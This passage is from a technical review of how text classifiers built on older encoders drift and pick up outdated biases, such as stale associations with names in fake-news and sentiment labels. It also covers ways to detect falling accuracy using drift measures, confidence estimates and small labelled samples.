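The publisher scores showed that a newer encoder doesn't always do better on old text. On politicians' tweets from 2012, with labels from 2020–21, accuracy was 53.6% for the encoder with the 2013 cut-off and 47.2% for the one with the 2022 cut-off. Memory of later events can raise a newer encoder's score on old text, while weaker knowledge of the period can lower it, and a single score gives only the combined effect.

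The safest choice for a historical test is an encoder whose training data ends before the test texts were written. ChronoBERT, a series of general English encoders that Brini used for comparison, has yearly training cut-offs up to 2024. None of these studies tested how the age of a BERT-sized encoder affects the labels it assigns, but fine-tuning each ChronoBERT encoder on the same labelled news would come close. The later encoders were trained on somewhat more text, up to 525 billion tokens against 460 billion for the first, so the comparison would still need a control like Brini's for longer training.

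## Tests for bias in ageing models

Here, a classifier is biased if its label or score changes systematically with a detail that should not matter to the task, such as the name, nationality or party of the person in the text. Overall accuracy does not show whether a classifier is biased. Suppose two hate-speech classifiers each check 1,000 hateful posts, half about each of two groups. The first misses 10% of the posts about each group, while the second misses 5% for one group and 15% for the other. Both miss 100 posts, but only the second is biased. A classifier can also become much less accurate on recent text without becoming biased.

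Which details a classifier should use depends on the task. A politician's party is reasonable evidence of a speech's political leaning, but it shouldn't affect whether the classifier labels a sentence as angry.

Many people expect older models to be more biased. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a "temporal bias" in which a model trained on a fixed snapshot of text keeps reproducing attitudes that have since become unacceptable. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because old and new models differ in much more than age.

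### From old news coverage to a wrong label

Suppose that until 2018, newspapers wrote about a politician called Anna Keller almost only in connection with a bribery case. Pre-training an encoder on that coverage makes its vector for "Keller" similar to its vectors for words about crime. A court acquits her in 2019, and by 2026 she is health minister.

A developer now fine-tunes the old encoder to sort current news by tone. None of the labelled examples mention Keller, but many mention crime, and most of those are negative. The output layer therefore learns to treat anything that resembles crime as negative, and the classifier labels "Keller opened a clinic in Bonn" negative.

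The same error can come from old labelled examples. If they date from 2018 and most of those about Keller are negative, even a new encoder will learn to associate the name with the negative label, so the developer needs newer labelled examples.

There is good evidence that associations in a model reflect the date of its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses that 13 models associate with different years to estimate which year counts as the present in each. The estimates differed from the actual pre-training cut-offs by 0.85 years on average. This result does not establish whether such associations survive fine-tuning and change labels.

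### How a counterfactual test works

A counterfactual test changes one detail of a text, such as a person's name, and checks whether the label or score changes. The tester starts with real texts of the kind the classifier will label. Invented templates would be easier to use, but small changes in their wording can change the measured bias. The tester uses a program to find the people named in the texts, and discards texts in which a different name would make no sense. For example, "US President Donald Trump" becomes false with almost any other name.

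Next, the tester replaces each name with many names from each group of interest, keeping the gender the same, and runs the classifier on every version. For sentiment, the score s(x) of a text x can be the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". With n texts and m names from group g, the average score change is

Δ_g = (1 / nm) Σ_i Σ_j [s(x_i with name j from group g) − s(x_i)]

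Here is one pair of sentences, with invented probabilities.

| Text | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Clarke missed the last train again. | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Salma Alaoui missed the last train again. | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

Suppose that replacing the name Emma Clarke in a text with Moroccan names changes the classifier's score by −0.15. Part of this change may have nothing to do with nationality, since any replacement can disturb a text. The tester should therefore also replace Emma Clarke with other English names. If those change the score by an average of −0.02, the bias is the difference, −0.13.

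Both sentences keep the label "negative", so a count of changed labels would not show this difference. For someone who sees only the labels, though, that count is more relevant.

### Names from 15 countries

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, ran such a test on four widely used Twitter classifiers. They searched 8,891 random English tweets for people's names. For each country, they made 50 versions of each suitable tweet by swapping in first names and surnames common in that country, although their abstract uses the term "country names". The table shows how the number of tweets given each label changed compared with the original tweets.

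| Names common in | Hate speech | Offensive | Anger | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% | +0.6% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% | −0.5% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% | −6.1% |
| Spain | +6.0% | +2.7% | −0.4% | −13.0% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% | −33.2% |

The classifier was more likely to label the same tweets as hate speech when they contained English names than when they contained Moroccan ones. If this holds more widely, a moderation system built on this classifier would miss more abuse aimed at people with Moroccan names than at people with English names.

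But the hate-speech figures seem to rest on a handful of tweets. The changes for all 15 countries are exact multiples of 0.5%, as one would expect if only four of the original tweets had the label "hate". With 50 versions of each tweet, there would be 200 hateful versions, and one more would be an increase of 0.5%. An increase of 23.5% would then be 47 more versions, or about one extra tweet.

The anger figure is better supported, because roughly a fifth of the original tweets appear to have had that label, judging by how the gains and losses of the four emotions balance out. Morocco is still an extreme outlier, as the next-largest increase in anger is India's 8.7%. Something peculiar to the list of Moroccan names could explain the difference.

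Sentiment scores fell for names from every country, and fell twice as much for Indian names as for American ones. Barriere and Cifuentes think scores fell overall because replacing a name can make a tweet less natural. The differences between countries are therefore more informative than the changes from the original scores.

They suspected that the bias comes from pre-training, and that names that were rare in the pre-training data get worse labels. To test this, they measured the pseudo-perplexity of each version of a tweet, which is higher when the text is less familiar to the encoder. Comparing versions of the same tweet removes most other differences. Less familiar versions tended to get a lower probability of being positive. The correlation between pseudo-perplexity and that probability was −0.14 overall and −0.18 for British names.

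That correlation is weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the scores, and for hate speech it was close to zero. Familiarity mattered more when the whole text was unfamiliar. In tweets machine-translated into Maori, the correlation between pseudo-perplexity and the probability of "negative" was 0.35, compared with −0.11 in English.

Differences in name familiarity could still plausibly make an ageing model biased. The name of a politician who became known after the pre-training cut-off is probably rare in the encoder's training text, so it might get a slightly worse score than a long-serving predecessor's name. However, Barriere and Cifuentes didn't compare encoders of different ages.

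### Names with a reputation

A politician's name conveys more than nationality. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences. They asked seven generative models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named.

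For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of names for which the sentence got label c. Entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if half the names get "neutral" and the other half "negative". The average over all sentences was above zero for every model in every language. Left-wing and centrist politicians tended to get more positive labels, and right-wing and far-right ones more negative labels.

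Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the differences between political camps disappeared. The models had evidently been responding to what they had learned about the real politicians, not just to how the names sounded. These learned associations can go out of date when a politician's reputation changes.

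A model can also learn a name's reputation from its labelled training examples. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested a Polish sentiment model they had built, which scores text from 0 to 100. When the model scored names alone, politicians from the United Right, which governed Poland until 2023, scored 5.8 points lower than those from the Civic Coalition, after adjusting for gender. The researchers then removed every training text that mentioned any of these politicians and retrained the model. The gap shrank to 1.6 points for names alone, and from 3.7 to 0.9 points for names in neutral sentences.

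Most of the bias therefore came from the labelled texts. The remaining gaps could be due to chance, since the analysis covers only 22 politicians. They could also come from pre-training or from texts about people connected with those politicians. Plisiecki and colleagues note that the training data still contained tweets about former president Lech Kaczyński, twin brother of party leader Jarosław Kaczyński.

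### Fake-news labels tied to names

In fake news datasets, the link between a name and a label can change abruptly. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often posts on the Chinese social network Weibo were fake when they mentioned a given name.

| Name | Items, 2010–17 | Share fake | Items, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
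| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |

A detector trained on the older items can learn that Trump's name is a sign of a real story, which would be a bad rule for 2018. Zhu and colleagues call this entity bias. A detector trained on the 2018 items could learn the opposite rule, which would make it more accurate on that year's news but also more likely to label a true story about Trump as fake.

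Their remedy is to train two networks together. One receives only the names in an item and outputs a score r_E. The other receives the whole text and outputs r_P. Training fits the combined prediction

ŷ = σ(α r_P + (1 − α) r_E)

to the label, where σ converts a score into a probability and α is 0.8. An additional loss term trains the names-only network to predict the label by itself. Since that network already accounts for what the names predict, the whole-text network has less reason to learn it. After training, the developer discards the names-only network and uses σ(r_P).

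With training items up to 2017 and test items from 2018, correcting for names raised BERT's macro-F1 by only about a point, from 0.760 to 0.771 on Weibo and from 0.787 to 0.797 on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news. On ten months of data from a working detection system in 2021, BERT's macro-F1 rose by a relative 0.6%. The method also deletes or masks random words during training, which may explain part of these gains.

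Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) tried the simpler approach of masking names before training and testing. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* uses "diachronic bias" to mean bias caused by the period in which a dataset was created. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in fake items. In posts about COVID-19 from 2020, the figure for "donald trump" was 98%.

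One method deletes all names, including those of places and organisations. Another replaces each person's name with an office or occupation from the database Wikidata, so that Obama in 2015 and Trump in 2020 both become "President of the United States". The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Training texts | Test texts | Names kept | Names deleted | People replaced by office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 2007–15 | COVID-19 posts, 2020 | 0.530 | 0.664 | 0.689 |
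| Celebrity news, 2016–17 | COVID-19 posts, 2020 | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.724 |
| Headlines, 2007–15 | Celebrity news, 2016–17 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Headlines, 2012–15 | Headlines, 2016–18 | 0.639 | 0.659 | 0.664 |

The gains of up to 18 points come from tests in which the topic, genre and source changed along with the date. Only the test in the last row uses a single collection, so its result is the better estimate of how much masking helps as models age. The gain there was 2.5 points, or 3.2 with a method that also deletes the names of places and organisations. The loss on celebrity news is weaker evidence because that test set has only 100 articles.

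Masking lowered accuracy only slightly on texts from the training collection. For the headlines, replacing people's names with their offices lowered it from 0.681 to 0.675. But the masks can themselves be out of date. In one example from Murayama and colleagues, a post from the COVID-19 pandemic mentions "PM Modi", and the program replaced "Modi" with "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office that Narendra Modi left in 2014.

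Masking also removes information that some tasks need. Without names, a detector can't distinguish a true report of one minister's resignation from a false report of another's.

### Changing the pre-training text

Testing whether pre-training can cause bias requires changing the pre-training text while keeping the labelled examples the same. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pre-training on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then fine-tuned the four resulting encoders on identical examples of hate speech and misinformation. The first four columns of scores show how well the classifiers detected hate speech against each group, and the last shows average accuracy over true and false news.

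| Extra pre-training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |

Training on left-leaning text made the classifiers one or two points better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, while training on right-leaning text made them slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning text also helped with hatred of men, but the two right-leaning encoders had the best and the worst scores there. They also report that classifiers of each leaning were stricter with misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning.

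The differences are small, but they are the most direct evidence in these studies that pre-training text can bias labels even when fine-tuning is identical. The order of events in the Keller example is therefore possible. However, the experiment does not test the effect of age, because both sides' texts cover the same years.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues split their texts at 20 January 2017, when Trump first took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later parts. They tested the models with the 62 statements of the political compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. To test RoBERTa, they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

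Training on the later text left most of the encoders further from the political centre. However, the hate-speech and misinformation classifiers didn't use these encoders, and an encoder's choice between "agree" and "oppose" doesn't show how a classifier built on it will label a post.

Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, compared encoders at much shorter intervals, using the Twitter encoders that Loureiro and colleagues had updated every three months from March 2020 to September 2022. Their tests contrast a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. A score of 50 means no preference, and a higher score means the encoder favours the stereotype.

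| | Average | Standard deviation over time |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all types of bias | 57.2 | 1.1 |
| StereoSet, religion | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all types of bias | 45.9 | 1.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 42.9 | 5.3 |

The overall scores hardly changed. On StereoSet, the score for religion rose from 51 to 63, but on CrowS-Pairs the same encoders favoured sentences that contradict religious stereotypes. Because these results conflict, they do not establish that the encoders became more prejudiced about religion.

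The stability isn't conclusive either. Each encoder started from the previous one, and the first from RoBERTa, so all of them may have kept the same older associations. Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados also tested encoders trained on successive periods of American English from 1810 to 2000. The overall score varied more on CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.6, but on StereoSet the standard deviation was still only 1.1. Stereotypes seem unlikely to have changed so little over nearly two centuries of social change, so the overall score may be too crude to detect the difference. These scores also describe the encoder alone, and earlier research cited in the paper found that they correlate only weakly with bias in a finished classifier.

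### New words in old classifiers

Labels can also change because a text uses a new word. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. In each pair, a term that entered the language between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling", replaces an older one without changing the meaning. Most of the models were generative, and the others included ready-made hate-speech classifiers.

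Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs. The highest rate was 16%, for the older generative model FLAN-T5-large, while GPT-4o changed 9.4% of its labels. A low rate isn't always a good sign, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never changes it.

These changes are bias only if the new words are more common in texts by or about a particular group. Otherwise they are a form of instability. It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the words being new, because a classifier may change its label when any unusual word appears. A comparison with rare but old synonyms would help to separate the effect of newness from that of rarity. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues took dates into account, they found no evidence that earlier exposure to the test material had affected the results.

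In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely on old associations, for example linking "gammon" with ham and missing its newer use as a political insult.

But the mix of posts also changed. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labelled every post harmless, so its F1 for that class depends only on q, the share of harmless posts. Its precision is q and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2q / (1 + q). This F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.828, so the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.

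The next table applies this to mT0-large, the example Di Bonaventura and colleagues use. The last column keeps the model's 2017 error rates and changes only the share of hateful posts.

| mT0-large | 2017 | 2022 | Expected in 2022 from the new share alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hateful posts | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| F1, harmless posts | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The new class prior accounts for almost all of the change, so at least for this model, the scores are not evidence that hate speech became harder to recognise.

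### Does age itself cause the bias?

To answer this for encoders, a study must both vary the date of the pre-training text and measure the labels a classifier assigns. Each of the studies above does only one of these.

| Study | What has different dates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Barriere and Cifuentes | nothing | labels and scores |
| Feng and colleagues, partisan classifiers | nothing | labels |
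| Feng and colleagues, split at January 2017 | pre-training text | responses to political statements |
| Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados | pre-training text | preference for stereotypes |
| Zhu and colleagues | labelled examples and test news | labels |
| Murayama and colleagues | labelled examples and test news | labels |

There is fairly strong evidence that old labelled examples cause outdated bias. The link between a name and the label "fake" can reverse within a year, and methods that weaken the influence of names help a little on later news. The evidence on old encoders is indirect. Pre-training text can bias the labels a classifier assigns, and its associations are dated, so an old encoder could well produce outdated bias. These experiments don't show how often this happens or how large the effect is.

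A direct approach would be to run the counterfactual test on an older and a newer ChronoBERT encoder, both fine-tuned on the same examples, with a control for the newer one's longer training. If the gap between two groups of names were −0.13 with the old encoder and −0.05 with the new one, age would account for −0.08. The test should include politicians whose reputation changed between the two encoders' cut-offs and others whose reputation stayed the same. If outdated associations cause the gap, it should change mainly for the politicians whose reputation changed.

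There is also little reason to assume that a newer encoder will be less biased. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, collected about 520,000 articles from 47 US news outlets and measured word associations in those with a known date for each year from 2010 to 2021. They tested, for example, whether names common among African Americans appear in contexts closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans do. Gender bias fell slightly over the 12 years, while bias about ethnicity and religion rose. Spliethöver and colleagues stress that the measure is unreliable, because different ways of computing the word vectors gave very different values for the same articles. Still, the results do not support the idea that news text steadily becomes less biased.

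Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues found BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT models, and suggest that the books in BERT's training text may be the reason. The difference would then reflect the kind of text as much as its age. Newer generative models also go through more stages of training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the total proportion of bias it measured roughly doubled from pre-training to 35.8% after a model was trained to follow instructions, and reached 51.5% after the final stage. A developer who replaces an old encoder with a recent generative model may therefore remove some outdated associations but introduce biases unrelated to the date of the text.

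## Warning signs that need few or no labels

Once a classifier is in use, new texts arrive without correct labels, so nobody can calculate its accuracy on them. The validation score from before release can't replace that measurement, since a classifier that scored 0.9995 on ISOT's familiar topics failed on the others. But the developer can still compare the old and new texts, and the classifier's outputs for each, to look for changes.

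### Comparing new texts with old ones

Length is the easiest thing to check. Suppose 40% of the training texts have fewer than 200 tokens, and 70% of this month's texts do. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares these shares at every length and takes the largest gap, which is at least 0.30 here. With 500 old and 500 new texts, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.09 less than 5% of the time. Counting the texts that exceed the encoder's limit is also useful.

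Vocabulary is harder to summarise in one number, and the familiarity score from the tests on later years was only a rough guide to performance. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) split changes in language into three parts and measured each by comparing a single text with the whole training set.

Vocabulary drift is a change in the content words, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For a text x with n content words, it is

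V(x) = −(1/n) Σ log P(w)

where P(w) is the word's share of all content words in the training texts. If a text has two content words, one with a share of 1 in 100 and one with a share of 1 in 10,000, its drift is (4.6 + 9.2)/2, or 6.9. If both had a share of 1 in 100, it would be 4.6.

Structural drift applies the same idea to grammar. A simple model learns from the training texts which part of speech tends to follow the previous four, and drift is high when a new text breaks those patterns. The headline "Minister resigns after report" has no articles, so its drift could be high if the training texts are in full sentences, even if every word is common.

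Semantic drift is a change in how a text uses familiar words. Chang and colleagues measured it by calculating the average cosine distance between a word's vectors in the new text and its vectors in the training texts, then averaging over all content words. "Moscow" in "Moscow Mitch" should score high on this measure, although the word itself is familiar.

Another option is to compare whole texts by averaging each text's token vectors and measuring how far that average is from the training texts. The vectors can come from the encoder before or after fine-tuning, and this choice affects the results below.

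### A classifier that tells old from new

A developer can train a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones, instead of choosing a statistic in advance to compare them. The developer mixes the two sets, trains the second classifier on half of the mixture, and tests it on the other half. Nobody has to label the texts by hand, because the developer already knows which set each one came from. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a version that uses logistic regression or a small neural network on vectors that represent the texts. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 on the held-out half means that the second classifier separated old texts from new ones about as well as chance.

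This method may miss a real change when there are few texts. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested it on images that they had altered in various ways. It detected 21% of the changes with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. Comparing the original classifier's output probabilities on old and new images detected 47% and 79% at the same sample sizes. This comparison requires almost no extra computation, since the classifier already produces those probabilities.

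News has the opposite problem. The AUC will often be high because the number "2026" or the name of a new minister reveals a text's date. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) gives the example of the "To:" line in newsgroup posts, which reveals the source but is of little use for finding names in the text. Elsahar and Gallé therefore give the second classifier only the original classifier's last-layer vectors, which should mostly contain information relevant to the task.

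### Does drift predict lost accuracy?

Elsahar and Gallé trained sentiment classifiers on 23 collections of reviews and tested each one on the other collections. They also trained a second classifier to tell the original collection from the new one. Using collections with labels, they fitted a straight line between the second classifier's success and the sentiment classifier's loss of accuracy, then used the line to predict the loss on a new collection. When the second classifier used the sentiment classifier's last-layer vectors, the predictions were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 for always predicting the average loss. The method needs several labelled collections, though three gave acceptable results. The sentiment classifiers were recurrent networks, so the figures may not apply to transformers.

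Chang and colleagues used RoBERTa and needed labels only from the training collection. They fitted a logistic regression that uses a text's drift to estimate the probability that the classifier will label it correctly. The average of these probabilities over a new collection is the classifier's predicted accuracy on it. They report the errors in these predictions relative to the error from assuming that accuracy won't change. The table converts these to approximate percentage points, using the mean and spread of the actual changes in accuracy.

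| What changed | Average change in accuracy | Error if assuming no change | Error with the three drift measures | Error with distance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product category of reviews | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Year of reviews | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Source of sentence pairs | −1.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

The three drift measures predicted accuracy better, but distance after fine-tuning was much better at identifying individual texts that the classifier would get wrong. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82, 0.83 and 0.68 on the three tests, compared with 0.60, 0.60 and 0.53 for the drift measures. A developer could therefore use distance to decide which texts a person should read first, but not to estimate accuracy.

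Accuracy hardly changed in these tests, especially between years, so they don't show whether drift measures could predict losses of 30 or 40 points like those on the political-leaning datasets.

### The classifier's own confidence

A classifier's confidence does not always drop on unfamiliar texts, so its probabilities may not move closer to 0.5. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. Using ten domains, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect machine-written text in nine and tested it on the remaining one. They did this for each domain in turn, with 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written test texts in total.

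The detector was nearly certain about 99.4% of the texts, giving each a probability of being machine-written of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Only 69% of these answers were correct. It gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a probability of at least 0.95. Someone who monitored only the detector's confidence would have seen no sign of these errors.

Of the roughly 3,080 near-certain errors that the figures imply, 3,019 were human-written texts labelled as machine-written. The detector must therefore have labelled about 80% of the texts machine-written, when the true share was 50%. Comparing the share of each label with its usual value could have revealed the problem, although a real increase in machine-written text would cause the same change.

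The detector still ranked texts fairly well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.934. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts, it caught 58.8% of the machine-written ones. Shen and colleagues then adapted a second version with ten labelled texts per class from the new domain. Combining the two versions raised the detection rate to 69.0%.

Confidence is more useful on familiar texts. Lepekhin and Sharoff (2022), in *Estimating Confidence of Predictions of Individual Classifiers and Their Ensembles*, classified Russian texts by genre with two transformers, a logistic regression and ensembles that combine their predictions. They ran each transformer ten times with random parts switched off, averaged the probabilities, and took the highest average as the confidence. When one correct and one wrong prediction from XLM-RoBERTa were paired, the correct one had higher confidence about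 82% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to have a person check the least confident predictions.

Lepekhin and Sharoff have only weak evidence for their conclusion that ensembles give more reliable confidence. The average gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions was 0.217 for the three-model ensemble and 0.211 for XLM-RoBERTa alone. When a correct prediction was paired with a wrong one, the ensemble gave the correct one higher confidence no more often than XLM-RoBERTa did. Genre made a larger difference. The ensemble ordered 93% of these pairs correctly for news, but only 64% for argumentative texts.

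The researchers also ran these tests on the same two collections they had trained on. When they trained the ensemble on one collection and tested it on the other, a set of blog posts, accuracy fell from 88% to 67%, but they didn't measure its confidence. An earlier study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), tested ensembles on text that differed from the training data. Of the methods it compared, only ensembles were consistently less certain on such text, but the models were again recurrent networks.

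### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a classifier's accuracy from its confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 old validation texts correctly. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that 100 of those texts, the same number as the errors, fall below it. If 180 of 1,000 new texts fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

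With DistilBERT, the threshold method's estimate was off by about 1.6 points on Amazon reviews from new reviewers and about 7 points on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Averaging the classifier's confidence was off by 8.0 and 16.8 points. Rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on old texts reduced those errors to 2.4 and 11.0 points. The threshold method did worse when a familiar class contained unfamiliar subtypes. It was off by 7 to 20 points on image collections of this kind, even after rescaling.

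Nobody has reported running this method on Shen and colleagues' detector. Nearly all of that detector's scores are at the extremes, so the estimate would probably depend on tiny differences, such as the one between 0.98 and 0.999.

Newer methods add other evidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) considers how the predictions spread across the classes as well as how confident they are. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a separate foundation model as well, on the grounds that a classifier's own outputs become less reliable as the data changes.

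In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of a classifier's correct and wrong answers, then asked them to predict which new answers would be wrong. They used these predictions to rank 15 US cities by how accurately classifiers detected offensive tweets there. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.64 with the true ranking. For sentiment in 15 product categories, the best correlation was only 0.39, and the model that had done best on cities was no better than chance. Accuracy barely differed between the product categories, which makes them hard to rank. A method like this may find the worst genre in a mixed stream, but it is less suited to detecting a small decline in accuracy.

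### What unlabelled texts can't show

All of these estimates depend on assumptions about what changed. Suppose a detector labels an item fake if its headline is alarmist and real otherwise. In its training data, half the items were fake, and 90% of the fake items and 30% of the real ones had alarmist headlines. So 60% of all headlines were alarmist, and the detector was 80% accurate. In a new batch, only 36% of headlines are alarmist.

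One explanation is that fake items have become rarer but look the same as before. In that case, 10% of the batch is fake, the classifier still gets 90% of fake items and 70% of real ones right, and its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72%. Another explanation is that alarmist headlines have become rarer, but an item with a given type of headline is as likely to be fake as before. In that case, alarmist items make up 36% of the batch and 75% of them are fake, 87.5% of the others are real, and accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%. The headlines are identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them alone which figure is right.

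Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine its accuracy on the new texts only if the assumptions about the change also determine how likely each label is for each new text.

Concept shift, a change in which labels are correct for the same texts, can happen without any warning sign in unlabeled data. If a platform widens its definition of hate speech and users keep writing the same posts, then text length, vocabulary, and the classifier's vectors and confidence all stay the same, but some of its labels are now wrong.

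The checks can also flag harmless changes. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The difference was easy to detect, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. Similarly, in the misinfo-general tests, the new vocabulary in COVID-19 articles didn't lower scores. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) therefore monitors disagreement between models instead of changes in the data. That may reduce false alarms, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the change.

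### What 200 labels can detect

A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions. If a developer draws n texts at random and the classifier's accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy and 200 labels, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 5.5 points. Suppose the developer knows that accuracy was 80% at release and raises an alarm when a sample's accuracy is below that by more than the margin. The last column shows how large a real fall in accuracy must be for this rule to detect it about four times out of five.

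| Labels | Margin of error, in points | Fall usually detected, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 17 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 4 |

An evaluator with 200 labels would usually detect a loss of ten points or more, like most of those on unfamiliar political datasets, but would usually miss the two-point loss from an old encoder in the tests on politicians' tweets. Comparing two months with 200 labels each is even less precise, with a margin of 7.8 points on the difference.

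Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, this rule has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each month, or about a 26% chance of at least one over a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a continuous monitoring method that limits the false-alarm rate.

A purely random sample can miss a failure in a small group. If speeches make up 5% of the texts, a sample of 200 contains only about ten. A classifier that labels 60% of speeches and 81% of other texts correctly still has an overall accuracy of about 80%. It's better to draw a fixed number of texts from each genre and length group every month. The developer can then calculate overall accuracy by weighting each group's result by its share of the incoming texts.

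But 200 labels are too few to measure accuracy precisely in small groups. Four genres would get 50 labels each, with a margin of error of 11 points. Dividing each genre into three lengths would leave about 17 labels per group. Pooling six months of labels gives 300 per genre and a margin of about 4.5 points, but it delays noticing a sudden change. Separate monthly totals can still show when accuracy fell.

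Rare classes need extra labels. If 1% of the items are fake, a random sample of 200 contains about two fakes, far too few to estimate recall, and finding 50 would take about 5,000 labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also counts these extra labels separately when labels come from a mixed stream. Checking 100 flagged items gives an estimate of precision with fewer labels, but it doesn't show how many fakes the detector missed.

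The unlabelled checks can also help the developer choose which texts to label next. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that the second classifier most confidently marks as new, and in their tests this distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. For texts, the developer should keep these labels separate from the random sample, because the newest-looking texts may be much harder to classify than the rest.
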